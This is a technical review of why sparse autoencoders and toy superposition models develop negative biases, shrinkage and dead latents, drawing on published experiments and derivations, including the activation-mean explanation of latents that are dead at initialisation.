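*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) defines shrinkage as the systematic underestimation of activations caused by the L1 penalty. Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by recording which latents fired in a trained encoder, then adjusting only the values of those latents to minimise squared error, with the decoder fixed. The adjustment raised activations on average in ReLU models but not in TopK models, which have no L1 penalty.

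*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the test. The adjustment raised the L1 model's activations by nearly a quarter on average and closed 91% of its reconstruction gap, while the TopK model's average activation did not change. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Chaudhry, Yano and Monod found that L1 training on a small language model, Pythia 70M, reduced activations by up to about 25% when about 22 latents were active per input.

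These tests measure activations, and a lower bias is only one way to reduce them. Shrinkage also depends on which latents fire together. If two active latents have decoder directions with overlap c, the loss is lowest when each activation is reduced by (λ/2)/(1 + c), which is λ/3 for an overlap of 0.5 and λ for an overlap of −0.5. The penalty also does harm beyond shrinkage, since the adjustment closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK models in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

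### One unit that both selects and measures

Negative biases also appear without an L1 penalty. Konda, Memisevic and Krueger (2014), in *Zero-Bias Autoencoders and the Benefits of Co-Adapting Features*, trained two kinds of autoencoder on small colour patches from CIFAR-10 photographs. The first, a contractive autoencoder with sigmoid units, had a loss that penalised hidden units for responding to small changes in the input. The second, a denoising autoencoder with ReLU units, learned to reconstruct clean inputs from corrupted copies. The hidden biases tended to be negative in both.

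Konda and colleagues attribute negative biases to the two functions of a hidden unit, which are to select whether its weight vector contributes to a reconstruction and to measure how much of that vector to use. Selection requires a threshold. In a ReLU unit, the bias sets this threshold, but it also changes the measured amount.

If all inputs have the same length, they lie on a sphere, and a unit with a negative bias fires only for inputs inside a round cap centred on the direction of its weight vector. When the inputs and the weight vector have length 1, the edge of the cap is where the cosine of the angle between them equals −b.

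| Bias | Angle from centre to edge of cap | Share of random directions inside the cap, in 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 50% |
| −0.2 | 78° | about 2% |
| −0.5 | 60° | about 1 in 20 million |
| −1 | 0° | none |

At a bias of −1, the cap is empty and the unit is dead. Real activations are not random directions, so a well-aligned unit fires far more often than the rates in the table. But in a high-dimensional space, a bias that has little effect on a well-aligned unit can make a poorly aligned one almost never fire.

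Negative biases help during training, according to Konda and colleagues, because they limit the model's capacity and make each unit respond to a small region. The harm is in the measurement. For an input x, let W_S contain the weight vectors of the active units as columns, and let b contain their biases. If encoder and decoder share their weights and the output has no bias of its own, the model reproduces x exactly when

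(W_S W_Sᵀ − I)x = −W_S b

With zero biases and perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, every combination of those vectors solves this equation, as long as the same units stay active. Three such units can therefore reproduce every point in a three-dimensional region. If the biases are nonzero and the weights are the same, the equation has no solution, because the output always differs from the input by W_S b.

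Longer weight vectors only partly compensate for negative biases. In the pentagon, the autoencoder reconstructs a present feature at its true strength only when x = 0.76. A group of units with negative biases also tends to reproduce a single point instead of a region, and Konda and colleagues compare this to clustering.

They call this point an attractor, but the equation above does not imply that repeated encoding and decoding would bring nearby inputs closer to it. If the active biases are negative, an exact solution requires W_S W_Sᵀ to stretch x, so at least some small deviations grow with each pass. An output bias can change this, but their derivation omits the one in their full model.

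In an L1-trained SAE, the shift is the shrinkage described earlier. When the active decoder directions are perpendicular, the reconstruction falls short by λ/2 along each of them. The pre-encoder bias cannot cancel this because it adds the same vector to every output, while the set of active latents changes from input to input.

To test whether the offset matters, Konda and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the hidden activations of a contractive autoencoder trained on whole CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was higher when they computed the activations with a ReLU and no bias than when they included the trained biases or used the original sigmoid. This comparison separates the effect of the bias from that of the learned weights, though only for classification, which does not need exact reconstruction. They also proposed an activation function that keeps the threshold but removes the offset.

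### When regularisation lowers the average pre-activation

Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016) asked in *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?* which penalties make hidden units fire less often. They assumed that the input dimensions are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the components of the residual are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_r. Their decoder reuses the encoder weights.

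Because the inputs average to zero, a unit's average pre-activation equals its bias, whatever its weights. This is the basis for the claim that sparsity requires an encoder bias. Without a bias, the average is always zero, so a unit can be inactive on most inputs only if the remaining few give it large positive values. Limiting the length of the weights limits how large those values can be. If the pre-activation is normally distributed, a unit without a bias fires on half of all inputs, and a bias of −2.33 times the weight length reduces this to 1%.

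The argument depends on centred data. If the inputs have a nonzero mean, the weights can raise or lower the average pre-activation by themselves. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) warns of a related problem, that the weights could compensate when a penalty is placed directly on the bias.

Theorem 1 of Arpit and colleagues compares two gradients. The reconstruction error can push the bias up or down by at most 2σ_r√n‖W_j‖, where n is the number of input dimensions and W_j the unit's weight vector. If the penalty λR satisfies

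λ ∂R/∂b_j > 2σ_r√n‖W_j‖

then the next gradient step lowers the average pre-activation, whatever the reconstruction error contributes.

For an L1 penalty, ∂R/∂b_j is the firing fraction P_j. To meet the theorem's condition, a unit with weights of length 1 that fires on 1% of inputs would need a λ more than 200 times the typical length of the residual. Under the exact gradient, λ need only exceed 2ρ_j. The theorem's condition is much stricter because its bound allows for a residual that always points along the unit's weights. P_j also shrinks as the bias falls, so a unit that meets the condition early in training may soon stop meeting it. The theorem therefore gives the direction in which a strong penalty pushes the bias but doesn't predict which units die.

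Corollary 1 applies to penalties that increase with each unit's average activation, such as L1. If the activation function's slope lies between 0 and 1, some λ exists at which a gradient step does not raise the average pre-activation. Corollary 2 gives the same result for penalties on the slope of the activation function, multiplied by a power of the weight length. It requires a convex activation function and applies to contractive autoencoders and, approximately, to denoising ones.

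ReLU satisfies the conditions of Corollary 2, but the corollary is of almost no use for it. ReLU's slope is either 0 or 1, and a small change in the bias does not alter the slope on a given input unless the pre-activation is exactly zero. The computed gradient of a contractive penalty with respect to the bias is therefore zero. Lowering the bias would still reduce the average penalty, because fewer inputs would activate the unit, but gradients computed one input at a time don't capture this effect.

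Arpit and colleagues tested the prediction using autoencoders with 1,000 hidden units, trained on handwritten digits and on patches from CIFAR-10. With weight vectors held at length 1, the fraction of hidden units that fired in contractive ReLU autoencoders did not change with the strength of the penalty. In denoising ReLU autoencoders, this fraction fell steadily as the noise increased, even though their approximate formula for that loss also gives the bias no gradient. The formula averages over all possible noise, which removes a first-order term. Training uses a limited number of noisy samples, so the term remains. When Arpit and colleagues trained with that term alone, the units again became sparser.

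These results fit the two cases that Konda and colleagues chose, which were sigmoid units with a contractive penalty and ReLU units with noise. A contractive penalty on ReLU units would have been a harder test of their claim that regularised training leads to negative biases.

As the denoising models with fixed weight length became sparser, the number of dead units began to rise only once the average firing fraction had fallen to about 5%. When the weight length was free, the average fraction did not fall below 10%.

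### Dead latents in recent theory

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) write in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that the L1 penalty continuously shrinks pre-activations, which can kill latents and make the surviving ones underestimate their features. The bias gradient supports these effects more fully than it supports the claim that the shrinking is continuous, because the push on a useful latent stops once ρ_j reaches λ/2. Their training method takes the biases out of gradient descent and adjusts them according to how often each latent fires.

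Simon and colleagues report that either a large sparsity penalty or a large learning rate can kill latents during training, even if none are dead at the start. They do not analyse this kind of death.

Chaudhry and colleagues offer an explanation based on overlapping decoder directions. For a fixed decoder, finding the activations that minimise squared error plus an L1 penalty is the lasso problem. An SAE has to approximate the solution with one layer of weights and a ReLU. When many directions nearly coincide, a small change in the input can move the best solution from one set of latents to another. The encoder would need very large weights to follow such jumps. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that training instead pushes the pre-activations of the unstable latents below zero.

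Their theorems show that adding a squared penalty on the activations makes the best solution change more smoothly. They do not prove that instability kills latents. That claim rests on an argument about what gradient descent will do, and the argument does not track how the bias changes during training.

The experiments support the claim that overlapping directions cause dead latents more than they support this mechanism. Chaudhry and colleagues generated data from 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions, with 16 active at a time. With independent directions, all methods worked reasonably well. When each direction consisted mostly of one shared vector, 97.7% of latents died in a TopK model, compared with 40.9% in a model trained with their modified penalty. But TopK has no L1 penalty, so the penalty cannot explain its dead latents. The shared vector probably also gave the activations a large mean,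 which can kill latents for a different reason.

In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) explain dead latents without using biases or a penalty. They assume features are so rare that almost all the loss comes from inputs with one active feature. One of their examples has two perpendicular features and two latents, and only the more active latent can fire. The first latent responds equally to both features and reconstructs either one as an equal mixture of the two. The second latent has zero weights and never fires.

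The squared error is 1/2 for each feature. Changing only the first latent's encoder, or only the decoder, cannot reduce this error as long as the same latents fire for the same features. Tang and colleagues call such a state a partial minimum. They prove that one exists for every division of features among latents that an encoder can produce, provided at least one latent responds to several features. Some of these divisions leave latents with no feature.

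The second latent in the example would be useful if it fired on only one of the features, since the residual there is large. It gets no bias gradient only because that gradient averages over inputs where the latent fires, and there are none. A falling bias is therefore only one way a latent can die. The theorem shows that such states exist, but not how often training ends in them.

### What can still move a dead latent

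If a latent outputs zero on every training input, its encoder weights w_j and bias b_j get no gradient, but its pre-activation, w_j·(x − b_pre) + b_j, can still change.

A dead latent can revive through changes in the shared pre-encoder bias, b_pre, which keeps training. Moving b_pre by a vector Δ changes latent j's pre-activation by −w_j·Δ on every input, so the same change raises the pre-activations of some dead latents and lowers those of others. In TopK models, a latent can also be dead because other latents always rank above it. Simon and colleagues found that such latents mostly revive when the activations of the live latents fall.

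Weight decay, which multiplies parameters by a number slightly below 1 at each step, can revive a dead latent only in some cases. If it applies equally to w_j and b_j while b_pre stays fixed, it scales the whole pre-activation by the same factor, so a negative pre-activation moves towards zero but never crosses it. If decay applies only to the weights, the pre-activation approaches b_j, so a latent with a negative bias stays dead and one with a positive bias eventually fires. Decaying only a negative bias revives the latent if its weights give a positive sum on some input. A squared penalty in the loss can behave differently under Adam, because Adam rescales each parameter's gradient separately and the weights and bias no longer shrink by the same factor.

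Many optimisers update parameters using a running average of past gradients, so a latent's parameters keep changing briefly after their gradient reaches zero. If the average retains 90% of its value at each step and the gradient was steady beforehand, the remaining movement adds up to about nine more steps of the last size. If the penalty silenced the latent, these steps usually push its bias further below the threshold. They can reactivate a latent only if the running average is still moving it upward, for example after a single unusual batch has pushed a useful latent just below zero.

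## Experiments with toy models: biases during training and what happens when they are set by hand

The loss formula gives the best bias for fixed weights, but it does not show where a training run ends up. Experiments with toy models can show this, because the experimenter knows every feature and can check which ones the model has lost.

### Where negative biases appear

Elhage and colleagues trained toy models with 20 features in five dimensions on data of varying sparsity. Each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it. When all features were always active, the model gave the five most important ones directions at right angles to each other and dropped the other 15, as a model without a ReLU would. On sparser data it stored additional features in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones. These first formed antipodal pairs, in which two features point in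 opposite directions, and then more complicated arrangements as the number of stored features grew. A model with 80 features in 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

According to the loss formula, the best biases differ between these stages. The best bias for a dropped feature is positive and equal to the feature's mean. Features at right angles do not interfere, and those in antipodal pairs interfere only negatively, so neither arrangement needs a negative bias. A negative bias starts to reduce the loss only in arrangements like the pentagon. Superposition is therefore possible without negative biases, as long as the model stores no more than two features per dimension.

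In the pentagon experiment described earlier, Elhage and colleagues also varied how often one of the five features occurred. The other four moved away from it when it became more frequent and closer to it when it became rarer. Below a certain frequency, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs and the rare feature's column went to zero.

The collapse is sudden because the two arrangements have separate loss curves, and the best solution switches where the curves cross. The formula for one active feature at a time gives a rough limit on where this happens. Suppose the fifth feature occurs r times as often as each of the others. A regular pentagon has a total error of 0.0475 × (4 + r), in the units used earlier. With two antipodal pairs, the only error comes from the missing feature, and it is r if the feature is silent or slightly less if the model outputs its mean. The two totals are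 equal at r = 0.21. A pentagon that adapts its shape to the rare feature does better than a regular one, so the true crossing is at a lower frequency. A feature can therefore be almost five times rarer than the others and still keep its direction.

A falling bias does not cause this collapse. The biases in the best solution without the rare feature are less negative than those in the pentagon solution, because the remaining four features no longer interfere positively with one another.

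Elhage and colleagues found models with two hidden dimensions much harder to train than models with three. They trained each one several times and kept the run with the lowest loss. Their results therefore describe good solutions, and a single run may well end with a higher loss.

### Counting silent features during training

Chen and colleagues followed individual training runs of models with six features in two dimensions and one feature active at a time. Each run used 1,000 training examples in batches of 20, a step size of 0.005 and 4,500 passes through the data. The runs started near a square, with a little random noise, so that they would pass through several poor solutions. The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly, and the level periods matched solutions already found with the formula.

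Each solution has a label such as 4⁺⁺⁻, where the digit is the number of corners of the polygon, each plus sign represents a mean-predicting feature, and each minus sign represents a corner of the square whose bias is so negative that its output is silent. Features that are neither corners nor mean-predicting also have negative biases and silent outputs, but they have no symbol in the label. A square with φ minus signs and σ plus signs therefore has 4 − φ live features, σ mean-predicting ones and φ + (2 − σ) silent ones.

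Chen and colleagues do not count features this way, but the counts can be worked out from their labels for each run they show. The losses below come from the formula, in which each silent feature adds 0.0556 and each mean-predicting feature adds 0.0486. The loss for 4⁺ agrees with the paper's value of 0.104.

| Plateaus | Live | Mean-predicting | Silent | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ → 5 | 3 → 4 → 5 | 2 → 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 → 1 | 0.153 → 0.104 → 0.069 |
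| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ → 4 | 2 → 3 → 4 | 2 → 1 → 0 | 2 → 2 → 2 | 0.208 → 0.160 → 0.111 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻ | 1 → 2 → 3 | 2 → 1 → 0 | 3 → 3 → 3 | 0.264 → 0.215 → 0.167 |
| 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻ | 1 → 2 | 1 → 0 | 4 → 4 | 0.271 → 0.222 |

In every sequence, the number of silent features stays the same, and each newly learned feature was previously mean-predicting. The final loss therefore depends on how many features were silent at the first plateau. With one silent feature, the model could reach a pentagon, but with four it ended with only two live features. None of these runs reached the hexagon, whose loss is 0.048.

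This pattern fits the gradients described earlier. Every training example affects the bias of a feature in the mean-predicting state, so differences between batches can move the feature out of that state, but they cannot change the bias of a silent output.

The evidence comes from a small number of runs. The main text shows one, and the appendix shows seven more, which Chen and colleagues describe as all the runs with a jump among 30 random seeds. Most of those seeds therefore produced no jump. A larger set of 400 runs, which started from more varied parameter settings, stopped at the same loss levels, but the paper does not list each run's sequence.

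The paper's summary of observed jumps includes one exception, from the pentagon with a silent sixth feature to one whose sixth feature predicts the mean, which would reduce the silent count from one to zero. None of the eight runs shown contains this jump. According to the formula, small gradient steps cannot produce it if the sixth output is silent on every input.

Chen and colleagues never observed a jump from the pentagon to the hexagon, and suggest that it may be unlikely at any given step. The zero gradient is a stronger reason when the sixth feature is silent, because more training steps would not produce the jump.

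### Features that start out silent

In a follow-up on the forum LessWrong, Neubauer and Assis traced silent features back to their starting values. They again used six features in two dimensions, but a feature that was present always had strength 1. Every input contained at least one feature, and each of the others was absent with probability S. They tried ten values of S from 0.426 to 1. For each value, they trained 200 models starting from a noisy square and 200 starting from a hexagon, for a total of 4,000 runs.

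The hexagon had columns of length √2 and biases of −1. When one feature is present at strength 1, its pre-activation is 2 − 1 = 1, and each neighbour's is 1 − 1 = 0. The reconstruction is exact, so a negative bias causes no error on this data. It does cause error in the model of Chen and colleagues, because feature strengths vary there and no single column length can offset the bias at every strength. If all strengths are 1 and features never occur together, two dimensions can hold 100 features without error, provided that each column has a squared length of about 507 and each bias is about −506.

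Models that started from the noisy square often ended with one or more dead features. Neubauer and Assis think these dead features are the main reason this group had a higher average loss. The features that stayed dead had generally started with a large negative bias and a short column. In one run at S = 0.671, the bias of such a feature did not change during training. In another run at S = 0.426, three of the six features ended with columns near zero and large negative biases.

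Training could still raise a large negative bias when the feature's column was long. In some models that started as hexagons and were trained on dense data, all the biases slowly rose from −1 to above zero. Each output still responded to its own feature, as the silence conditions predict, so the gradient could change the biases.

The best solutions also changed with density, from hexagons at S of 0.964 and above to pentagons and squares on denser data. At S = 0.426, where an average of 3.9 of the six features are present at once, the models with the lowest loss had only positive biases. An output is then more often on than off, and negative interference reduces it when it should be on, so a negative bias would reduce it further.

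Models that started from the noisy square seldom found the hexagon with a step size of 0.005. They found it more often in a few additional runs with a step size of 0.05, possibly because larger steps can move a feature out of a shallow local minimum.

### Setting the biases before training

Biases can also become positive when the ReLU is on the hidden layer, as it is in a sparse autoencoder. Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of their toy model and found that training made all the hidden biases positive. This kept the units above zero, where the ReLU has no effect. A ReLU on the hidden layer therefore does not lead to negative biases unless switching units off also lowers the loss.

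Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, studied tasks that do give such a reason. They generated 512 features, each active on 1/64 of inputs, so eight were active on average. A fixed random matrix compressed the 512 features to 64 numbers, which were the model's input. The model had a hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU units with biases, followed by a linear layer without biases. The main experiments used no sparsity penalty.

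The first task was to recover the 512 original features. The second was to produce a different random compression of them. In the third, the input was the compressed difference between two feature vectors, and the model had to output the absolute value of the difference for each feature. This task used 2,048 hidden units.

Jermyn and colleagues wanted hidden units that each respond to a single feature, called monosemantic units, because these are easier to interpret. To measure this, they presented each feature alone at full strength and divided each unit's largest response by the sum of its responses to all features. They counted a unit as monosemantic if this ratio was above 0.999. Dead units score zero, so they do not inflate the count.

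In the first task, models whose biases started near zero all reached the same loss, but their solutions depended on the learning rate. At low learning rates, most units responded to many features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic unit each and another five had two. The monosemantic units had moderately negative biases, while the units that responded to many features had positive ones. A model can therefore handle interference on this task equally well with or without a large group of negative biases.

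Jermyn and colleagues then initialized the biases near −1 to steer training toward the monosemantic solutions. A typical weighted input at the start was only about 1/8, so no unit fired, and with every gradient at zero the whole layer would have stayed dead. They therefore applied weight decay only to the biases, which slowly moved them toward zero until some units began to fire and gradients could train them. As described earlier, decay can revive a dead unit in this way. They switched the decay off for the second half of training so that it would not affect the final solution.

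With this method, models trained at every learning rate had many monosemantic units, and their loss was equal to or slightly lower than before. The exact starting value hardly mattered below about −√ε, where ε is the fraction of inputs on which a feature is active (−0.125 for ε = 1/64), and 30–50% of units became monosemantic. That share fell quickly at higher starting values, because many units could already fire at the start.

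The final models contained several groups of units, which their biases separate clearly:

| Final bias | Response | Apparent function |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately negative | One feature | Recovers that feature and ignores weak readings |
| Positive | Most features | Adds a small amount to each output in proportion to its input |
| Near zero | Weak, with small weights | Unknown |
| Very negative | Rarely fires, even with several features active | None |

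With 32 input dimensions, 33 units had positive biases. With 64 dimensions there were 65, and with 128 there were about 130. Together these units compute an almost linear function of the input, which requires only about as many units as the input has dimensions. Their positive biases keep them above zero, as with the hidden units in the model of Elhage and colleagues.

The method lost the units with very negative biases. They appeared only at the highest learning rate, 0.03, and Jermyn and colleagues do not say how many there were. These units rarely fired, but some may have fired often enough to keep a small gradient. Losing them did little harm because the layer had 1,024 units and needed only 577, one for each of the 512 features plus 65 linear units.

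The effect of starting with a negative bias depended on the layer's width. With 16 to 128 units, the starting bias made no visible difference to the loss. With 256 to 512 units, models that started with a negative bias did slightly worse than those that started near zero, and with more than 512 they did better. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively take this to mean that models share units between features mainly because they have too few units.

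The method also depends on how fast the bias decays. If features are very rare, the model learns slowly, and the decay removes most of the negative bias before the model has learned much. The same problem occurred in the absolute-value task, where many models still ended with units that responded to several features. Slower decay fixed this in both cases but made training longer.

An L1 penalty on the hidden activations gave similar results at its best setting. The penalty changes which solutions have the lowest total loss, so making it too strong harms the final reconstruction. The starting bias only changes which solution training finds, so decay that is too slow mainly makes training take longer. Jermyn and colleagues point out that the two methods can be combined.

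The trained models give some direct evidence of what the negative biases do. When a feature had one monosemantic unit, that unit's output stayed at zero until the feature reached a strength of about 0.4. In a model trained on features four times rarer, the threshold was about 0.3. Fewer active features cause less interference, so weaker signals are more reliable and the threshold can be lower. Features with two monosemantic units had two thresholds, at about 0.4 and 0.8 in the first model. The output rose steeply between them and then followed the true strength closely. The second unit thus corrected some of the error that a single bias causes.

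### A loss that ignores absent features

If negative biases exist to suppress false outputs, they should serve no purpose when the loss doesn't penalize those outputs. We can test this by changing the loss to count only the error at one active target feature.

A small experiment used 100 features, two hidden dimensions and no ReLU. The target feature had a strength between 0 and 1, and other features could be present at strengths up to 0.1. After training, every feature had a direction in the hidden plane. When each feature was presented alone, its own output was the largest for 31 of the 100. This number rose above 50 with fewer other features present. Under the usual loss, a model of this size without a ReLU would store only two features.

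The changed loss makes the task much easier. Suppose 100 columns of length 1 are spread evenly around a circle and one feature is active at full strength. That feature's output is exactly right, but the squared outputs of the 99 absent features add up to 49. With a ReLU they would still add up to 24. A model that always outputs zero has an error of 1, so under the usual loss, dropping the features would be much better than storing them this way.

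If the loss ignores absent features, the interference terms drop out of its formula and only each feature's own error remains. For a column of length 1, that error is lowest at a bias of zero, so nothing pushes the bias below zero. The pressure toward negative biases in the toy model therefore comes from false outputs for absent features.

The experiment is weaker evidence for this than the formula, because it removed the ReLU along with the usual loss, and a bias cannot act as a threshold without a ReLU. It mainly shows that superposition depends on what the loss measures. The positive biases that Neubauer and Assis found on dense data are a better test of the cause, because their models kept both the ReLU and the full reconstruction loss, and the biases changed sign when only the data changed.

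### What toy data leaves out

Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks, but were much less certain about its geometry and the course of training. Most of the evidence on silent features concerns geometry and training. Using only two hidden dimensions may also exaggerate the problem, since adding a third made training much easier. None of these experiments shows how often features go silent in a model with hundreds of dimensions.

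The features in most of these experiments were also independent or never occurred together. Elhage and colleagues trained a model on three pairs of features whose members always appeared together. When the data was sparse, the model arranged the features in a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. When the data was denser, it merged each pair into a single direction. Neither member of a merged pair is silent, so counting silent outputs would miss that the model no longer represents the two features separately.

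Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network, so researchers cannot count the ones that a model fails to represent. Those who train sparse autoencoders instead count latents that never fire, but a latent can be dead even if other latents represent every feature. The models of Jermyn and colleagues, like sparse autoencoders, have a wide hidden layer with biases, but their training compares the outputs with known correct answers.

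The mean of real activations can also be large compared with their variation, which is enough to put many latents below zero before training begins.

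## Latents that are off before training because of the activation mean

Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with identical settings on activations from different networks. Almost no latents died on the language model GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Within the protein model ESM3, the share of dead latents ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the layer. The team traced these differences to the mean of the activations. In layers with many dead latents, a few dimensions have large values that hardly change between inputs, and these values switch many latents off before training starts.

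Most of the experiments use TopK SAEs. A latent in these models is dead-by-ReLU if its pre-activation is negative on every input, and dead-by-TopK if its pre-activation is sometimes positive but never among the k largest.

### A constant shift and a varying signal

If all biases start at zero, a latent's first pre-activation is w·x, where w is its row of encoder weights and x is the activation vector. With μ as the mean activation vector, this splits into two parts:

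w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first part, the shift, is the same for every input. The second part, the signal, varies with the input and averages to zero.

Suppose the activations have 1,000 dimensions. One of them always equals 1,000, and the others vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If w has length 1 and points in a random direction, its weight on the constant dimension is typically about ±0.03, so the shift is about ±32. The other 999 dimensions together add a signal with a standard deviation of about 1. A latent with a shift of +32 therefore fires on every input, and one with a shift of −32 fires on none. Only the few latents with almost no weight on the constant dimension fire on some inputs and not others.

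Outlier severity, γ, compares the two parts:

γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖

where σ is the vector of the dimensions' standard deviations. In the example, γ is about 32. Only the length of the mean vector matters, so ten dimensions with a mean of 316 each have the same effect as one with a mean of 1,000.

### The share of latents that start dead

The initial encoder weights of each latent are a random vector of length 1 in d dimensions. The dot product of such a vector with a fixed vector v is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖v‖/√d. The shifts of the latents therefore have a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d. The signal has a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d, because ‖x − μ‖ is close to ‖σ‖ for a typical input.

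Consider a latent with a shift of −t. It fires only on inputs whose signal exceeds t. If the signal is normally distributed, each input has a probability of 1 − Φ(t√d/‖σ‖) of activating the latent, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Multiplying by the number of inputs, N, gives the expected number that activate it. Simon and colleagues treat the latent as dead if this number is below 1, which is the case when

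t > C‖σ‖/√d, with C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N)

For 100,000 inputs, C is about 4.26. The last step is to find how many latents have a shift below −C‖σ‖/√d. Dividing this threshold by the standard deviation of the shifts, ‖μ‖/√d, gives

P(dead-by-ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

The number of dimensions cancels, so the formula applies equally to small and large networks.

A similar argument covers TopK. When γ is high, the shifts differ so much between latents that the signal can barely change their order, and almost the same k latents win on every input. To join them, one of n latents has to exceed a nearly constant value, t_k‖μ‖/√d, where t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n). Replacing zero with this value in the derivation gives

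P(dead-by-TopK) ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ)

With 64 winners out of 8,192 latents, t_k is 2.42. The table shows the results of both formulas for 100,000 inputs. By symmetry, the share of latents with a positive pre-activation on every input equals the share with a negative pre-activation on every input.

| γ | Always negative | Always positive | Sign depends on the input | Never among the top 64 of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
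| 1 | 0.001% | 0.001% | nearly 100% | formula unreliable |
| 5 | 20% | 20% | 61% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 98% |
| 40 | 46% | 46% | 8% | 99% |

The dead-by-ReLU share cannot rise above 50%, because w and −w are equally likely at initialization. About half the latents therefore have a positive shift, however large the mean is. At high γ, most of these fire on every input in a ReLU SAE, so they count as alive even though whether they fire carries no information about the input.

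In a TopK SAE the limit is much higher, 1 − k/n, or 99.2% in this example. The TopK formula counts all latents that are never among the top k, including those that are always negative. At γ = 15, about 39% of latents are dead-by-ReLU and another 60% are sometimes positive but never among the top k. Simon and colleagues count these two groups separately in their training experiments.

The share of latents that count as dead also depends on the number of inputs checked. At γ = 5, the formula gives 27% of latents dead-by-ReLU for 1,000 inputs and 17% for a million. On real activations, the measured rates levelled off at about 100,000 inputs.

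### Tests on artificial and real activations

To set γ directly, Simon and colleagues generated artificial activations with 50 dimensions. Each was a weighted sum of five directions, drawn from 100 fixed random ones, plus a constant in one dimension. As they raised the constant, increasing γ from about 1 to 50, the share of dead latents at initialisation rose at every step. The dead-by-ReLU share stayed close to the formula's prediction, and the TopK formula was accurate for γ above 3. The pattern held when they changed the width of the SAE or the value of k, and when they changed γ by altering the variation instead of the mean.

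The artificial data largely satisfies the assumptions, so it mainly tests the algebra. Simon and colleagues ran a harder test on real activations from 454 layers of 19 language, image, protein and DNA models, with no fitted parameters. The rank correlation between γ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for dead-by-ReLU and 0.89 for dead-by-TopK, where 1 would mean that both put the layers in the same order. Layers of the same model resemble one another, so this is weaker evidence than 454 independent cases would be, but the relationship also held between model families.

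The correlation depends on how one measures γ. Some networks produce much longer activation vectors for certain inputs than for others, which inflates ‖σ‖. While the biases are zero, lengthening an activation vector multiplies all its pre-activations by the same positive number, so their signs and order stay the same. Simon and colleagues therefore normalised each vector before computing γ, though they trained the SAEs on the original vectors. In the image model DINOv3-7B, normalising raised γ by a median factor of 5.3. Without normalisation, the correlation between γ and death across that model's layers was −0.61, whereas the predicted correlation was positive.

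The ReLU formula predicts too many dead latents when the signal has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest of 100,000 signals was typically 8.0 standard deviations above zero, compared with 4.3 for a normal distribution. Such extremes can activate latents that the formula counts as dead. At γ = 10, raising C to 8 lowers the prediction from 34% to 21%. The formula was within 1% in layers with nearly normal activations and 5–9% too high in layers with clearly heavy tails. Simon and colleagues therefore describe it as an upper bound on the dead-by-ReLU rate at initialisation.

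### How dead latents return

Neither kind of dead latent gets a gradient through its own output, so both depend on changes elsewhere in the SAE to become active. Simon and colleagues separated the possible causes by training SAEs on artificial activations with γ = 20 for 2 million steps. They compared ordinary training, training with a frozen pre-encoder bias, and training with an auxiliary loss for dead latents.

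In all three conditions, most dead-by-TopK latents returned within about 200,000 steps. The latents best aligned with the mean fire on every input at first and learn to reconstruct the mean. Their decoder directions have a fixed length, so their activations must grow large to do this. Once they have captured the mean, their activations shrink, and the value needed to enter the top k falls sharply. Latents that had never been in the top k can then enter it on some inputs. At one point Simon and colleagues attribute the shrinking to the bias taking over the reconstruction of the mean. But the activations shrank on almost the same schedule when the bias was frozen, so the bias cannot be the main cause.

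Dead-by-ReLU latents took far longer to revive. In ordinary training, their number was still falling after 2 million steps. Freezing the pre-encoder bias kept those that began below zero dead throughout. The bias revives them by moving toward the mean μ, so the shift shrinks from w·μ to w·(μ − b_pre).

The initial formula shows how much of the mean the bias has to learn. At γ = 20, the bias had learned about 90% of the mean after 2 million steps, leaving an offset equivalent to γ = 2, at which random weights leave only 1.7% of latents below zero. At γ of 30 or more, the bias learned only 50–70% of the mean. If it learned 60% at γ = 40, the remaining offset would be equivalent to γ = 16, and about 40% of latents would still be below zero. In these high-γ runs, 75–90% of all latents were still dead after 2 million steps.

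When dead-by-TopK latents return, they also cause other latents to die. As the activations of the winning latents shrink, some of these latents fall below zero on every input and become dead-by-ReLU. Simon and colleagues call this collateral death. It was negligible at γ = 8. At γ = 14, the dead-by-TopK share fell by 52 percentage points during the sharp drop, while the dead-by-ReLU share rose by 15. At γ = 30, the changes were −32 and +31 points, so the total dead share hardly moved. In one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the changes were −79 and +76 points.

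A moving bias can make collateral death worse because it lowers the pre-activations of latents that point towards the mean. A latent that has just fallen below zero may therefore keep falling. When the bias was frozen, such latents stayed near zero.

### Why the bias learns slowly and what the auxiliary loss can do

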